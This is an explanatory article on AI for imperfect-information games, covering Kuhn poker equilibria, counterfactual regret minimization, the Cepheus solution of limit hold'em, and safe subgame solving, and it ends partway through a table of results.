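# Superhuman AI in Games of Hidden Information and Mixed Motives

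## Why hidden information and shared interests make games hard for machines

Games have been test problems for artificial intelligence since the field's first years, when Alan Turing and Claude Shannon designed programs to play chess. A program counts as superhuman at a game when it beats the best human players. Programs have reached that level in checkers, chess and Go. In those games both players see the whole board and know every earlier move, which game theorists call perfect information.

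Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy are games of imperfect information, in which a player does not know something relevant that another player knows. In poker, players cannot see the cards in other players' hands. In Stratego, a board wargame, each side sets out 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see. In Diplomacy, seven players, each running a European power, write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. They also need one another's help to make progress.

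Size alone does not explain why such games are hard. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has fewer possible states than checkers. Yet a poker program first won a meaningful match against professionals 17 years after the checkers program Chinook first won a game against the world champion (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*).

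The classic chess program looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves, estimating the value of the positions at the tips, and working back to the present on the assumption that each side will pick whatever is best for itself. This works because a chess position has one value, which doesn't depend on how the pieces got there (apart from a few facts such as the right to castle) or on what the opponent would have done in a different position. Koller and Pfeffer argued in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* (1995) that no variant of this procedure reproduces the reasoning a poker player needs.

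### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn simplified poker until he could solve it completely. The deck has three cards, which later writers call the jack, queen and king. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either passes or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls (matches the bet, so that the higher card wins) or folds (gives up the pot). After a pass, the second player can also pass, in which case the higher card wins, or bet, in which case the first player must call or fold.

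Suppose the first player holds the queen, passes, and faces a bet. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two if the second player has the jack and loses two if he has the king. If he bets only with the king, calling always loses two chips. If he bets with either card, the two are equally likely and calling breaks even on average, which is better than folding. The value of calling therefore depends on how he would play both cards, although he holds only one of them.

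*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that in chess it is enough to move to the most valuable position, but under imperfect information a decision's value also depends on the strategies everyone has used so far, including what they would have done with other cards. The problem gets harder as more information is hidden. A player in Texas hold'em can hold 1,326 different hands, while Stratego allows more than 10^33 arrangements of the pieces.

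In Kuhn poker, a first player who holds a queen cannot tell whether her opponent holds a jack or a king, so she has to follow the same rule in both positions. The two positions form an information set, which is all the game positions that a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six for each player. A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, gives the probability of each action at each information set. A mixed strategy leaves some choices to chance, while a pure strategy leaves none.

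A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' fixed strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that players may mix.

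Kuhn found every equilibrium of his game. The table gives the probability of putting in a chip in each situation.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player, having passed, calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Second player bets after a pass | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first player may choose any α from 0 to 1/3. The second player has no such freedom, because his equilibrium strategy is unique.

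The game's value is the average payoff over the six possible deals. The arithmetic is easiest with α = 0, where the first player always opens by passing.

| First player | Second player | Course of the hand | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both pass | −1 |
| Jack | King | King bets, jack folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Jack bets 1/3 of the time, queen calls 1/3 of those bets | +2/3 |
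| Queen | King | King bets, queen calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Jack bets 1/3 of the time, king calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Both pass | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, so averaged over the six deals, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. Every other permitted α gives the same figure. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to her having to take the initiative.

In the solution, the second player sometimes bets with a jack, even though a jack can never win a comparison. The bet is a bluff, because it earns money only when the opponent folds. If he bet only his kings, a first player with a queen would fold to every bet, and his king would never collect more than one chip from her. Because he also bluffs, folding every time would lose her some hands that her queen would have won.

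If he bets every king and a third of his jacks, then a bet she faces with a queen comes from a jack one time in four. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, an average loss of one chip, which is the same as folding, so she does equally well either way. If he bluffed with fewer jacks, she would do best to fold every queen, and if he bluffed with more, she would call every time and his bluffs would lose chips.

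The first player, on the other hand, can avoid bluffing by choosing α = 0 and opening with a pass whatever she holds. If she ever opens by betting with a king, she has to bet with a jack a third as often. Kuhn also showed that when the bet is twice the ante (the chip each player puts in at the start), there is an equilibrium without bluffing and the value of the game is zero. If the opponent holds a queen and always folds it, a bluff with a jack turns a loss of one ante into a gain of one, an improvement of two antes. If the opponent holds a king, the bluff loses the whole bet. With a bet of two antes, the gain and the loss cancel.

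Exploitability is the amount a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against an opponent who plays the best response to it. If the second player never bluffs with his jack but otherwise follows the table, the first player's best response is to bet every king, pass with everything else, and fold to any bet. The first player then wins 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18, so the second player's strategy has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per hand. The second player cannot reduce that loss by changing how often he calls with a queen.

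### What an equilibrium guarantees

Kuhn poker is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Equilibrium play has a special status in such games because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what is at stake. A player who has to announce a pure strategy in advance loses, because the opponent simply picks the choice that beats it. A player who hears the other's announcement first wins. But a player who announces "each with probability one third" gives nothing away, since every reply does equally well against that mixture. Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game: once players may mix, it no longer matters who has to reveal a strategy first. In symbols, let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when she uses strategy x and he uses strategy y. Then

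max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. The left side is the highest expected payoff she can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest he can hold her to. In Kuhn poker, both equal −1/18.

An equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least the value of the game on average against anyone, including an opponent who has read the strategy in full. Any equilibrium strategy for one side also forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. The value need not be zero for each seat, and in Kuhn poker it is negative for the first player, but players usually alternate seats. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a poker program that tries to profit from weak opponents, averages its Kuhn poker results over both seats so that break-even is zero. Over both seats, an equilibrium player does not lose on average,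 though it can lose in a single session.

This guarantee limits losses, but it can also mean winning less against a weak opponent. Against the second player who never bluffs, an equilibrium first player still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, although the best response would win. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) measured how long it takes to learn the best response in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*. They had a program play Kuhn poker as first player against fixed, flawed opponents and estimate each opponent's habits from the hands it saw. Even in this small game, the better of their two learning methods needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum against one opponent, and the other method still had not after 900. A program could do better than equilibrium much sooner without getting close to the maximum. But real poker has far more situations to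 learn about, a human opponent may play only 50 or 100 hands, and people change how they play. These difficulties make the safe strategy an attractive target for a program, if it can find one.

### Where the methods of chess break down

AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combined looking ahead with self-play, or learning by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Both methods have problems in games of imperfect information.

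*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows how looking ahead can fail, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays it, every choice averages zero. A program that looks one move ahead, as a chess program would, and uses the equilibrium value of each position it could reach, therefore gives all three choices a value of zero. It can't work out the equilibrium percentages from those values. They are equally consistent with choosing rock every time, which loses to anyone who notices and switches to paper. The value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it, and a chess program has no way to record that.

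Self-play fails in a different way, by going in circles. The naive version trains each new program to beat the latest one. If the first program always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each program beats the one before it, but after three rounds of training the learner is back where it began.

Naive self-play relies on the assumption that a program which beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* why this assumption can fail. It holds when a single rating captures each player's strength, so that the higher-rated player is always the favorite. No such rating exists in rock-paper-scissors, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Most games mix the two types. Balduzzi and colleagues expect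 such cycles to be common in games with simultaneous moves or imperfect information, such as poker and StarCraft.

An old remedy, fictitious play, has each player choose the best response to the opponent's whole record of play instead of only the latest strategy. If that record contains rock, paper and scissors in equal parts, no response can profit from it on average. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium, even while their latest strategies keep changing. The programs that mastered full-scale poker used faster methods, but they too approached equilibrium by averaging over many rounds of self-play.

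### Three kinds of game

The minimax theorem's guarantees depend on a game having two sides with opposed interests. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason so much game research has focused on such games, since a program can compute a solution in advance and rely on it against any opponent. Chess, two-player poker and Stratego are all games of this kind.

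In six-player poker, each player competes alone. The winnings still add up to zero, and an equilibrium still exists by Nash's theorem. But an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing on average, as it does in the two-player game, because two opponents can together make a third lose money. This is less of a problem in practice because the rules forbid collusion and most players fold early, so many hands end up with only two players.

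In a mixed-motive game, players can gain by cooperating even though their interests partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these games with games of pure common interest and associates mixed motives with problems of trust, deception and commitment.

Diplomacy belongs in this class even though it is formally a seven-player zero-sum game, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes it. Its map has 34 supply centers, provinces that let a player keep units on the board, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright, which only one player can do. A zero total rules out shared gains only when there are two players. With seven, any two can both do better at the expense of the other five.

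The rules of Diplomacy push players to cooperate. All units are equally strong, so a lone unit cannot force its way past another. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France orders its unit in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders its unit in Munich to the same place. The two units bounce off each other, and Burgundy stays empty. If France also orders its unit in Marseille to support the move, it has two units against one and gets in. Germany cannot stop this alone. It needs Italy to attack Marseille from Piedmont, which cuts the support and brings back the bounce. Germany and Italy share an interest that turn but may be at war the next. In the full version of the game, players send each other private messages before giving orders. They can promise anything, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

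Draws give players another shared interest. When one player nears the 18 centers needed to win, the others often band together to stop them, and the survivors can then agree to a draw. Under one common scoring rule, the survivors split the win equally. Under another, each survivor's share is proportional to the square of their center count, so three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centers would score about 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15. A player with 8 centers and no hope of winning therefore still has a share of the draw to protect, and needs allies to do it.

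Diplomacy is mixed-motive only between allies, though, and only while their alliance lasts. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which proposes a variant of the game, criticizes the standard rules as a test of cooperation because skilled play includes betraying others and making deals at a third party's expense. Bargaining problems arise only within smaller groups of players, since no outcome is better than another for all seven players.

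## Cepheus: solving two-player limit poker

Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, compared with 12 in Kuhn poker. Each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear in three stages, and the players bet before the first stage and after each one. In 2015 a University of Alberta program called Cepheus came so close to an equilibrium of this game that its creators declared the game essentially solved.

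Researchers had long solved small poker games with linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of information sets, which rules it out for hold'em. Bowling and colleagues cite Koller and Pfeffer's 1997 statement that researchers were unlikely ever to solve full-scale poker.

### Shrinking the game

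Researchers therefore built their programs on smaller versions of poker. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) divides the work into three stages: shrinking the game to one that plays similarly, computing an approximate equilibrium of the small game, and translating the resulting strategy back to the full game. The first stage, called abstraction, can be lossless or lossy.

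Lossless abstraction merges only situations that should be played the same way. Before any shared cards appear, the ace and king of hearts are worth the same as the ace and king of spades, so a program can treat them as one hand. Merging such hands leaves limit hold'em with 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, more than 300 times as many as the largest poker game solved before Cepheus.

Lossy abstraction also merges hands that are only roughly alike. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, ranked hands by the average square of their final probability of winning and cut the ranking into ten equal groups, or buckets. Among hands with the same average chance of winning, squaring gives a higher score to those whose chance is likely to change more. A hand equally likely to become a sure winner or a sure loser scores 0.5, while a hand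 that stays at a 50% chance of winning scores 0.25. At each later stage they divided every bucket into ten. The resulting game had 57 million information sets.

Abstraction can also remove actions. In no-limit poker a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips, so programs prepare for only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets some other amount, the program has to treat it as one of the sizes it knows. Let x be the opponent's bet and A and B the nearest known sizes below and above it, all as multiples of the pot. A rule that Sandholm and a colleague proposed in 2013 treats x as A with probability

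(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

If the program has strategies for bets of 1 pot and 99 pots, and the opponent bets 50 pots, the program treats the bet as 1 pot with probability 1/51. A rule based on linear distance would do so half the time, making the program easy to exploit. Sandholm still considered bet translation a significant weakness, because clever bet sizing could beat even the best no-limit programs of the time.

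A program can also save memory by using imperfect recall. An abstract game normally has perfect recall, so the player's early buckets remain part of every later situation. Keeping them uses much of the available memory on the final betting round, where most information sets lie. Under imperfect recall, the program drops the earlier buckets and divides its current hands into finer ones instead. Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues report in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* that their program won one limit and one no-limit hold'em event with this method at the 2008 computer poker competition.

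Later card abstractions usually discarded the whole history of a hand. In *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) worked out the finest distinctions such abstractions can draw and found that even these lose a lot of useful information. In their tests on hold'em-style games, an abstraction that kept the history produced stronger strategies. *KrwEmd* (2025) then introduced a practical way to group hands by their chances of winning, taking earlier stages into account.

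### When a finer abstraction plays worse

Researchers expected a finer abstraction to give a stronger strategy because it is closer to the real game. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that it can give a weaker one. They used Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks, and each player holds one card and the players share another. When the abstraction merged jacks and queens for both players, the first player's strategy was exploitable for 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. Distinguishing all three ranks raised the figure to 360. Adding a bet size also increased exploitability. In a no-limit version, a strategy from a game whose only bet was all-in was exploitable for 238, and adding a pot-sized bet raised the figure to 373.

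Part of their smallest example shows how this happens. One player chooses A or B, and the opponent chooses c or d. A earns 8 against c and 0 against d, while B earns 5 against c and 6 against d. If the abstract game contains only B and c, its solution is B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If A is added to the abstract game, the solution switches to A, because A earns 8 against c. But in the full game the opponent can reply with d, and A then earns 0. Adding A let the player exploit an opponent who was missing an action. This cannot happen if the opponent's side of the game is left unabstracted, but a game with even one full side is usually too large to solve.

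Nobody knew how much this mattered in real hold'em, because finding a best response meant visiting all 9.17 × 10^17 game states, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) cut the work to 76 processor-days. Their main idea was to walk through the game as an outside observer sees it, with only the bets and shared cards, while keeping a list of how likely the opponent is to hold each hand. The same list works for all 1,326 hands the opponent might face, because he cannot see which one it is.

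Results are in mbb per hand, or thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) won or lost per hand. By a common rule of thumb, a strong professional aims to win at least 50 from a weaker opponent. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The programs tested from the 2010 competition were exploitable for between 135 and 422. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat a version of Alberta's Hyperborean by only 3 mbb per hand, but a best response would have won 300 from Rockhopper and 135 from Hyperborean.

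Finer abstractions generally lowered exploitability in limit hold'em, so pathologies seem to be uncommon in games of this size. However, as solving continued, strategies kept improving within the abstract game, while in the real game they improved quickly at first and then slowly became more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues compared this to overfitting, in which a learning system adapts to the peculiarities of its training data.

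### Counterfactual regret minimization

Avoiding these problems meant solving a version of the game large enough to need no lossy abstraction. The algorithm that eventually made this possible, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), comes from a 2007 paper by Zinkevich and colleagues.

Suppose a player has used the strategies x1, x2, ..., xT over T rounds, while her opponent used y1, y2, ..., yT. As before, u(x, y) is her average winnings when she plays x and he plays y. Her average regret is how much more she would have won per round with the best single strategy, used in every round:

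R = (1/T) × max over x of the sum over t of [u(x, yt) − u(xt, yt)].

Regret matching is a simple way to reduce average regret. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned than the action she took. In the next round she chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. With totals of 3, 1 and −2, she takes the first action with probability 3/4, the second with probability 1/4, and never takes the third. If no total is positive, she gives every action the same probability. Whatever the opponent does, her average regret over T rounds falls toward zero at least as fast as 1/√T.

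A player could in principle treat each complete poker strategy as one action and apply regret matching to the lot. But even Leduc hold'em, with 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 pure strategies. CFR instead keeps a separate set of totals at each information set, with one total per action. For this it needs a way to value a single decision in the middle of a game. The counterfactual value of an information set I is

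v(I) = the sum, over positions h in I and endings z that can follow h, of q(h) × p(h, z) × u(z).

Here u(z) is the player's payoff at the ending z, and p(h, z) is the probability of getting from h to z under the current strategies. The weight q(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to h if the player always acted to reach it. The value is counterfactual because it leaves out the player's own probability of reaching h. If CFR included that probability, a player who had stopped entering a situation would learn nothing more about how to handle it, and might never discover that entering it had become a good idea.

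Define v(I, a) the same way, except that the player always takes action a at I. The regret for action a in this round is v(I, a) − v(I), and CFR adds it to the running total for a.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is never more than the sum of the largest positive regret totals at each of her information sets. If she switched to another strategy, her gain would be the sum of her gains at each information set, each multiplied by the probability that she reaches that set under the new strategy. No probability exceeds one, so the sum of the positive local regrets is at least as large as her total regret. Regret matching at each information set separately therefore drives down average regret for the whole game. The bound on average regret is proportional to the number of information sets and to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. CFR's memory use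 grows only in proportion to the number of information sets.

Low regret leads to equilibrium through the average strategies. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' averages over all rounds, and let w be the first player's average winnings. If both players have an average regret of at most ε, then

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − w ≤ ε, and w − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ ε.

Adding these gives

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε,

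so neither player can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average strategy. The argument gives no such guarantee for the last strategies, xT and yT, which may keep swinging from one extreme to another.

The proof assumes perfect recall, and Waugh and colleagues give a game in which averaging fails without it. One player picks left or right and tells the other, who can either abstain and lose 1 or play on. If she plays on, she forgets what she heard and has to name the direction, winning 2 if she is correct and losing 10 if she is wrong. She has two sensible strategies: abstain on left and answer "right", or abstain on right and answer "left". Against a player who always picks left, they earn −1 and 2, an average of 0.5. But if she averages their probabilities at each decision, she plays on half the time and then names either direction with equal probability, which earns −2.5 on average. Poker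 programs with imperfect recall used CFR anyway, because it worked well in practice.

### One update in Kuhn poker

In one Kuhn poker decision, the first player holds a queen, has passed, and faces a bet. Every strategy starts out uniform, so each player puts in a chip half the time at every decision, whatever the card. Each deal has a probability of 1/6.

| Second player's card | Weight q | Payoff if she calls | Payoff if she folds |
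|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | +2 | −1 |
| King | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | −2 | −1 |
| Counterfactual value | | 0 | −1/6 |

She currently calls half the time, so her strategy's value is −1/12. The regret for calling is 0 − (−1/12) = 1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/6 + 1/12 = −1/12. Only calling has a positive total regret, so she always calls in the second round.

The same calculation also changes the strategies at the other information sets. After one round, the second player always bets a jack or a king after a pass, and the first player opens with a bet whatever she holds. In the second round, she never has to decide whether to call a bet after passing with a queen, because she never passes. CFR still updates that decision, because q does not depend on her own choices. Each weight is now 1/6, calling is worth 0, folding is worth −1/3, and her strategy is to always call.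 The regrets for this round are 0 and −1/3, which brings the totals to 1/12 for calling and −5/12 for folding.

CFR averages her strategies, weighting each round by the probability that her own choices lead her to the decision. That probability was 1/2 in the first round and 0 in the second, so after two rounds her average strategy still calls half the time. In equilibrium she calls with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

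### Faster versions

A full round of CFR visits every position in the game. Monte Carlo versions save time by visiting only a sample. Zinkevich and colleagues dealt the cards at random in each round, so each round visited only 18,496 of the 1.65 × 10^12 positions. Two billion such rounds took less than 14 days on four processors and produced a strategy exploitable for 2.2 mbb per hand within its own abstract game. In external sampling, which became the most popular method, the program also samples the opponent's actions but still tries every action of the player whose regrets it is updating.

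Oskari Tammelin, a Finnish software developer, found a version that was faster by an order of magnitude or more. His method, CFR+, described in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014), resets any negative total to zero after each round, updates the two players in turn instead of together, and gives later rounds more weight in the average.

The Kuhn example shows why the first change helps. If the second player now stops bluffing and bets only his kings, folding a queen becomes better than calling by 1/6 per round. Under CFR, the total for folding starts at −5/12 and takes three rounds to become positive. CFR+ would have reset that total to zero, so after one round the totals are 1/12 for calling and 1/6 for folding, and the first player folds two thirds of the time. The many zeros also make the regrets easier to compress.

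CFR+ is much faster than CFR in practice, although the original proofs give it no better guarantee. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) offered a partial explanation by proving a limit on CFR+'s tracking regret, which compares a player's results with those of a plan that may change over time instead of one fixed choice. Updating the players in turn also works far better than theory guarantees, and researchers were still studying the reason in 2026, for example in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*

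CFR+ learns slowly when some actions lead to very large losses. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives the example of a choice among payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round, the player chooses each action with equal probability, for an average loss of about 333,333. The regrets for the first two actions are then 333,333 and 333,334, so the player chooses between them almost evenly in the next round. CFR+ needs 471,407 rounds to settle on the best action. Linear CFR, which weights each round's regrets by the round number, needs 970.

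Linear CFR does worse than CFR+ in games without such mistakes. Brown and Sandholm's discounted CFR is a compromise that shrinks old positive regrets gently and halves negative ones every round. It matched or beat CFR+ in every game they tested, usually beating it by a factor of two or three. Discounting also speeds up sampled versions of CFR, while the changes in CFR+ do not.

All of these versions keep a table with an entry for every action at every information set. Neural versions replace the table with a network that estimates the regrets, so what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. In Deep CFR, one network learns regrets from sampled play and another learns the average strategy, so buckets don't have to be designed by hand. Most neural methods imitate the original CFR. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025)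 introduced one that imitates the faster variants. It converged faster than comparable neural methods on standard test games and played more strongly in a large poker game.

Graphics processors have also made CFR faster. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote the algorithm as matrix operations that can run in parallel. Their program was up to four orders of magnitude faster than OpenSpiel's versions of CFR running on an ordinary processor. OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games and algorithms, is a general research tool, so the gain over a specialized poker solver would probably be smaller.

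### The solution

Cepheus used CFR+ on the whole game, merging only hands that are exactly equivalent. Storing its strategy and regrets in the ordinary way would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers and compressed them by a factor of about 13 to fit into 10.9 terabytes on the disks of 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores. They split the game into 110,565 parts, which the computers updated in parallel. Each iteration took about an hour. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, the strategy was exploitable for 0.986 mbb per hand.

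Cepheus plays the strategy from the final iteration of CFR+, although the classic convergence proof covers only the average strategy across iterations. In CFR+, the final strategy often approaches equilibrium too. Bowling and colleagues also computed an average, but discarded it because it was more exploitable. They did not need to rely on a convergence proof for the final strategy because they calculated its exploitability directly.

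A game is weakly solved when researchers have a strategy that secures at least the game's value from the starting position. Cepheus gives up a little less than 1 mbb per hand against a best response, and Bowling and colleagues asked whether anyone could notice. They imagined a person playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, always using the best response and never making a mistake.

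The standard deviation of a single hand's result is about 5 big blinds. Over N hands, the standard deviation of the average result is 5/√N big blinds, or about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) for a lifetime of 61 million hands. For 95% confidence that a player is really winning, the average has to be at least 1.64 times that, or about 1.05 mbb. A perfect opponent's edge over Cepheus is 0.986 mbb per hand, which falls short, so the opponent would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. "Essentially solved" means that the remaining error is this small compared with luck, although a computer that played billions of hands could still detect it.

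The calculation also proved that the dealer has an advantage, winning between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand when both sides play perfectly. On its first action as dealer, Cepheus almost never just calls, which matches the advice professionals already gave. It also makes the last allowed raise of the first betting round less than 0.01% of the time as dealer, although some strong players do so with many different hands. As the non-dealer, it plays more hands than most people do. Other equilibrium strategies for the game may differ.

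Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus online, and visitors played more than 3.5 million hands against it. Cepheus won 170 mbb per hand overall. To separate skill from luck, the researchers ranked the regular players by their results on half of their hands and measured them on the other half, where the top fifth still lost 87 mbb per hand.

Cepheus won far less from older programs than a best response would have, because an equilibrium strategy does not adapt to an opponent's weaknesses. A best response would have won 441 mbb per hand from Hyperborean 2009 and 267 from Hyperborean 2008, but Cepheus won 19 from the newer program and 23 from the older one. Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals in 2008, lost 22 mbb per hand to Cepheus and would have lost 235 to a best response.

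## DeepStack and Libratus: beating professionals at two-player no-limit poker

Cepheus computed its whole strategy before it played a hand. That approach fails in no-limit hold'em, where bets have no fixed size. In the version researchers use, players bet in whole chips and start each hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. This gives the two-player game about 10^161 decision points, compared with roughly 10^14 in the limit game. No computer could visit them all.

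Earlier no-limit programs played a strategy computed for an abstract game of about 10^14 situations, and professionals still beat them. Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb per hand in 2015. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) also cites tests with local best response, an exploiter that picks the most profitable action at each turn, assuming nobody will bet again. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of four abstraction-based programs, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

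A chess program can analyze the position on the board in detail and ignore the rest of the game. A poker program could try something similar by following a coarse strategy at the start of a hand and then solving what remains in fine detail. Researchers call what remains a subgame, which includes everything that can follow a given sequence of bets and shared cards, for every pair of hands the players might hold. But the right strategy in a subgame can depend on parts of the game outside it.

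### The coin-toss game

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, demonstrate this with a two-player game that starts with the toss of a fair coin. Only the first player sees how it lands. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can play, and the second player then guesses how it landed. She loses $1 if the guess is correct and wins $1 if it is wrong.

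If he guesses heads with probability p, playing earns her on average 1 − 2p when the coin lands heads and 2p − 1 when it lands tails. She plays or sells, whichever earns her more.

| Probability that he guesses heads | Her best plan | Her average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play heads, sell tails | $0.25 |
| 1/4 | Any plan does equally well | $0 |
| 1/2 | Sell heads, play tails | $0.25 |
| 1 | Sell heads, play tails | $0.75 |

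He does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Playing then earns her the same as selling, whichever way the coin landed. He can't push her average below zero, because she could always sell.

Now suppose that selling earns her $0.50 with tails and loses her $0.50 with heads. His best strategy is now to guess heads three quarters of the time and tails one quarter, although the guessing game is unchanged and she has not sold the coin. A program that looked only at the guessing game could not distinguish the two cases. If it guessed heads and tails equally often, it would lose an average of $0.25 per round in both.

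### Safe subgame solving

Subgame solving starts from a blueprint, a coarse strategy for the whole game, and tries to improve it in the subgame that play has reached. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint is poor. The first player plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The second player guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays the first player $1. The first player's best response to this is to sell heads and play tails, which earns her $0.50 on average.

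Unsafe subgame solving, the most obvious method, assumes that she has followed the blueprint so far. Under that assumption, a coin she plays is heads with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 3/5, so he should always guess heads. But she can deviate from the blueprint. If she sells every heads and plays every tails, she averages $0.75, so his refined strategy is worse than the one he started with.

Safe subgame solving drops the assumption. Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling published the basic version in 2014. The program adds a decision at the start of the subgame. The opponent, knowing her hidden information, either enters the subgame or takes an alternative payoff and stops. That payoff is the most she could earn from this point against the blueprint. In the example, it is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails.

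The program then solves this enlarged game. She can't earn less than the average alternative payoff, because she can always opt out. She can't earn more, because he could play the blueprint, against which entering never beats opting out. So his new strategy can't let her earn more than the alternative payoff with either coin. If it did, she would enter with that coin, opt out with the other, and exceed the average. His new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the blueprint. The same argument applies to poker hands.

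Always guessing heads fails this test, because she would enter with tails and earn $1 instead of $0.50. Guessing heads between half and three quarters of the time passes. The blueprint also passes, even with its forfeits, so the method prevents harm but doesn't guarantee improvement. A stricter version, Maxmargin, maximizes the smallest gap between her alternative payoff and what she can earn by entering. It guesses heads 5/8 of the time and cuts her average to $0.375.

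That is still well above zero, because the calculation ignores the option to sell. A first player who plays with heads has turned down $0.50, so the second player can let her earn up to $0.50 there before playing becomes attractive. Raising the alternative payoff for heads from $0 to $0.50 extends the permitted range down to guessing heads one quarter of the time, which is optimal. Brown and Sandholm call this Reach subgame solving. In poker, it means that a program need not defend much against hands that an opponent should have folded much earlier. Several subgames may share the same allowance, however, so the program has to divide it among them.

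Programs had not used safe methods in matches because those methods were too cautious and lost to unsafe ones. Brown and Sandholm loosened them by replacing each alternative payoff with an estimate of what the hand would be worth if both sides played well. This gives up the strict guarantee, and the resulting strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint. But if no estimate is off by more than Δ, it is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. The approach relies on a coarse abstraction giving roughly accurate values even where its strategy is bad. In a two-round version of hold'em, an abstraction 0.02% of the full game's size produced a strategy that a best response could beat by 112 mbb per hand, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb, close to the true value of about 37.

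The table shows exploitability in mbb per hand for two reduced versions of no-limit hold'em. The safe method here includes the estimates and the Reach allowance.

| Method | Two betting rounds | Three betting rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe subgame solving | 397 | 79.3 |
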